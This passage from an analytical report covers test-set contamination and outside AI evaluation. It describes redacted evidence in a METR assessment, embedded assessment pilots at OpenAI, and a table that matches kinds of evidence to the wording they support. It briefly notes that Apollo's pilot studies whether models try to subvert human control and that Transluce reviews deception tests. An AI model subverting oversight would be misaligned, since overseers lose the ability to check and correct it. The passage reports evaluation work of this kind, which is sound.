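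Outsiders also have to trust evidence they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders could have the same difficulty checking a finding about whether a model was trained on a test.

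OpenAI's pilot programmes have narrower aims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its plan to spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, which is different from checking whether a model trained on those tests.

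Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that is closer to what a contamination check would need. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and study its models during training, evaluation and internal use. The team aims to find out whether models try to subvert human control, and agreed rules limit what the team can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

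Adding a contamination check to such arrangements would require little new infrastructure. An evaluator could search the data from each training stage for test items and report the number of matches without revealing any other training text. If there were matches, the evaluator would need to see the records of how the data was selected and speak to the people who chose it.

### What an observer can write

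Each kind of evidence supports a different claim.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A drop on new items of matched difficulty, after checking for lookups | "The result is consistent with exposure to the test." |
| Word-for-word recall that comparable unexposed models cannot match | "The model very probably saw these test items in training." |
| The same recall in the version from before post-training | "It very probably saw them before post-training." |
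| A comparison with an otherwise identical model that had no exposure | "Exposure raised the score by about this many points." |
| Test items in a dataset that the developer selected and used for training | "The developer trained the model on test items." |
| Records or reliable testimony that the people responsible knew the items were there and chose to use them | "The developer deliberately trained on the test." |

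One of these claims can be proved without proving all the others. For example, a developer's messages might prove that it trained on the test deliberately, even if no one could measure any effect on the score.

In the invented example, the evidence supports only the wording in the first row, even with test-item training at 47%. Word-for-word recall would justify a stronger claim about what the model saw, but it would not justify saying that the developer "trained on" the test items, because many readers would take that to mean that somebody chose them. An anonymous accusation such as the one against Meta can be reported as "a person claiming to be a former employee alleged", and a company's denial as "the company denies".

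Saying that a developer trained on test items by mistake is also a claim about intent, and it needs its own evidence, like the evidence from the audit of Soofi S's data. Without such evidence, an observer who finds test items in data a developer chose should write that the developer trained on them and that the reason is unknown.
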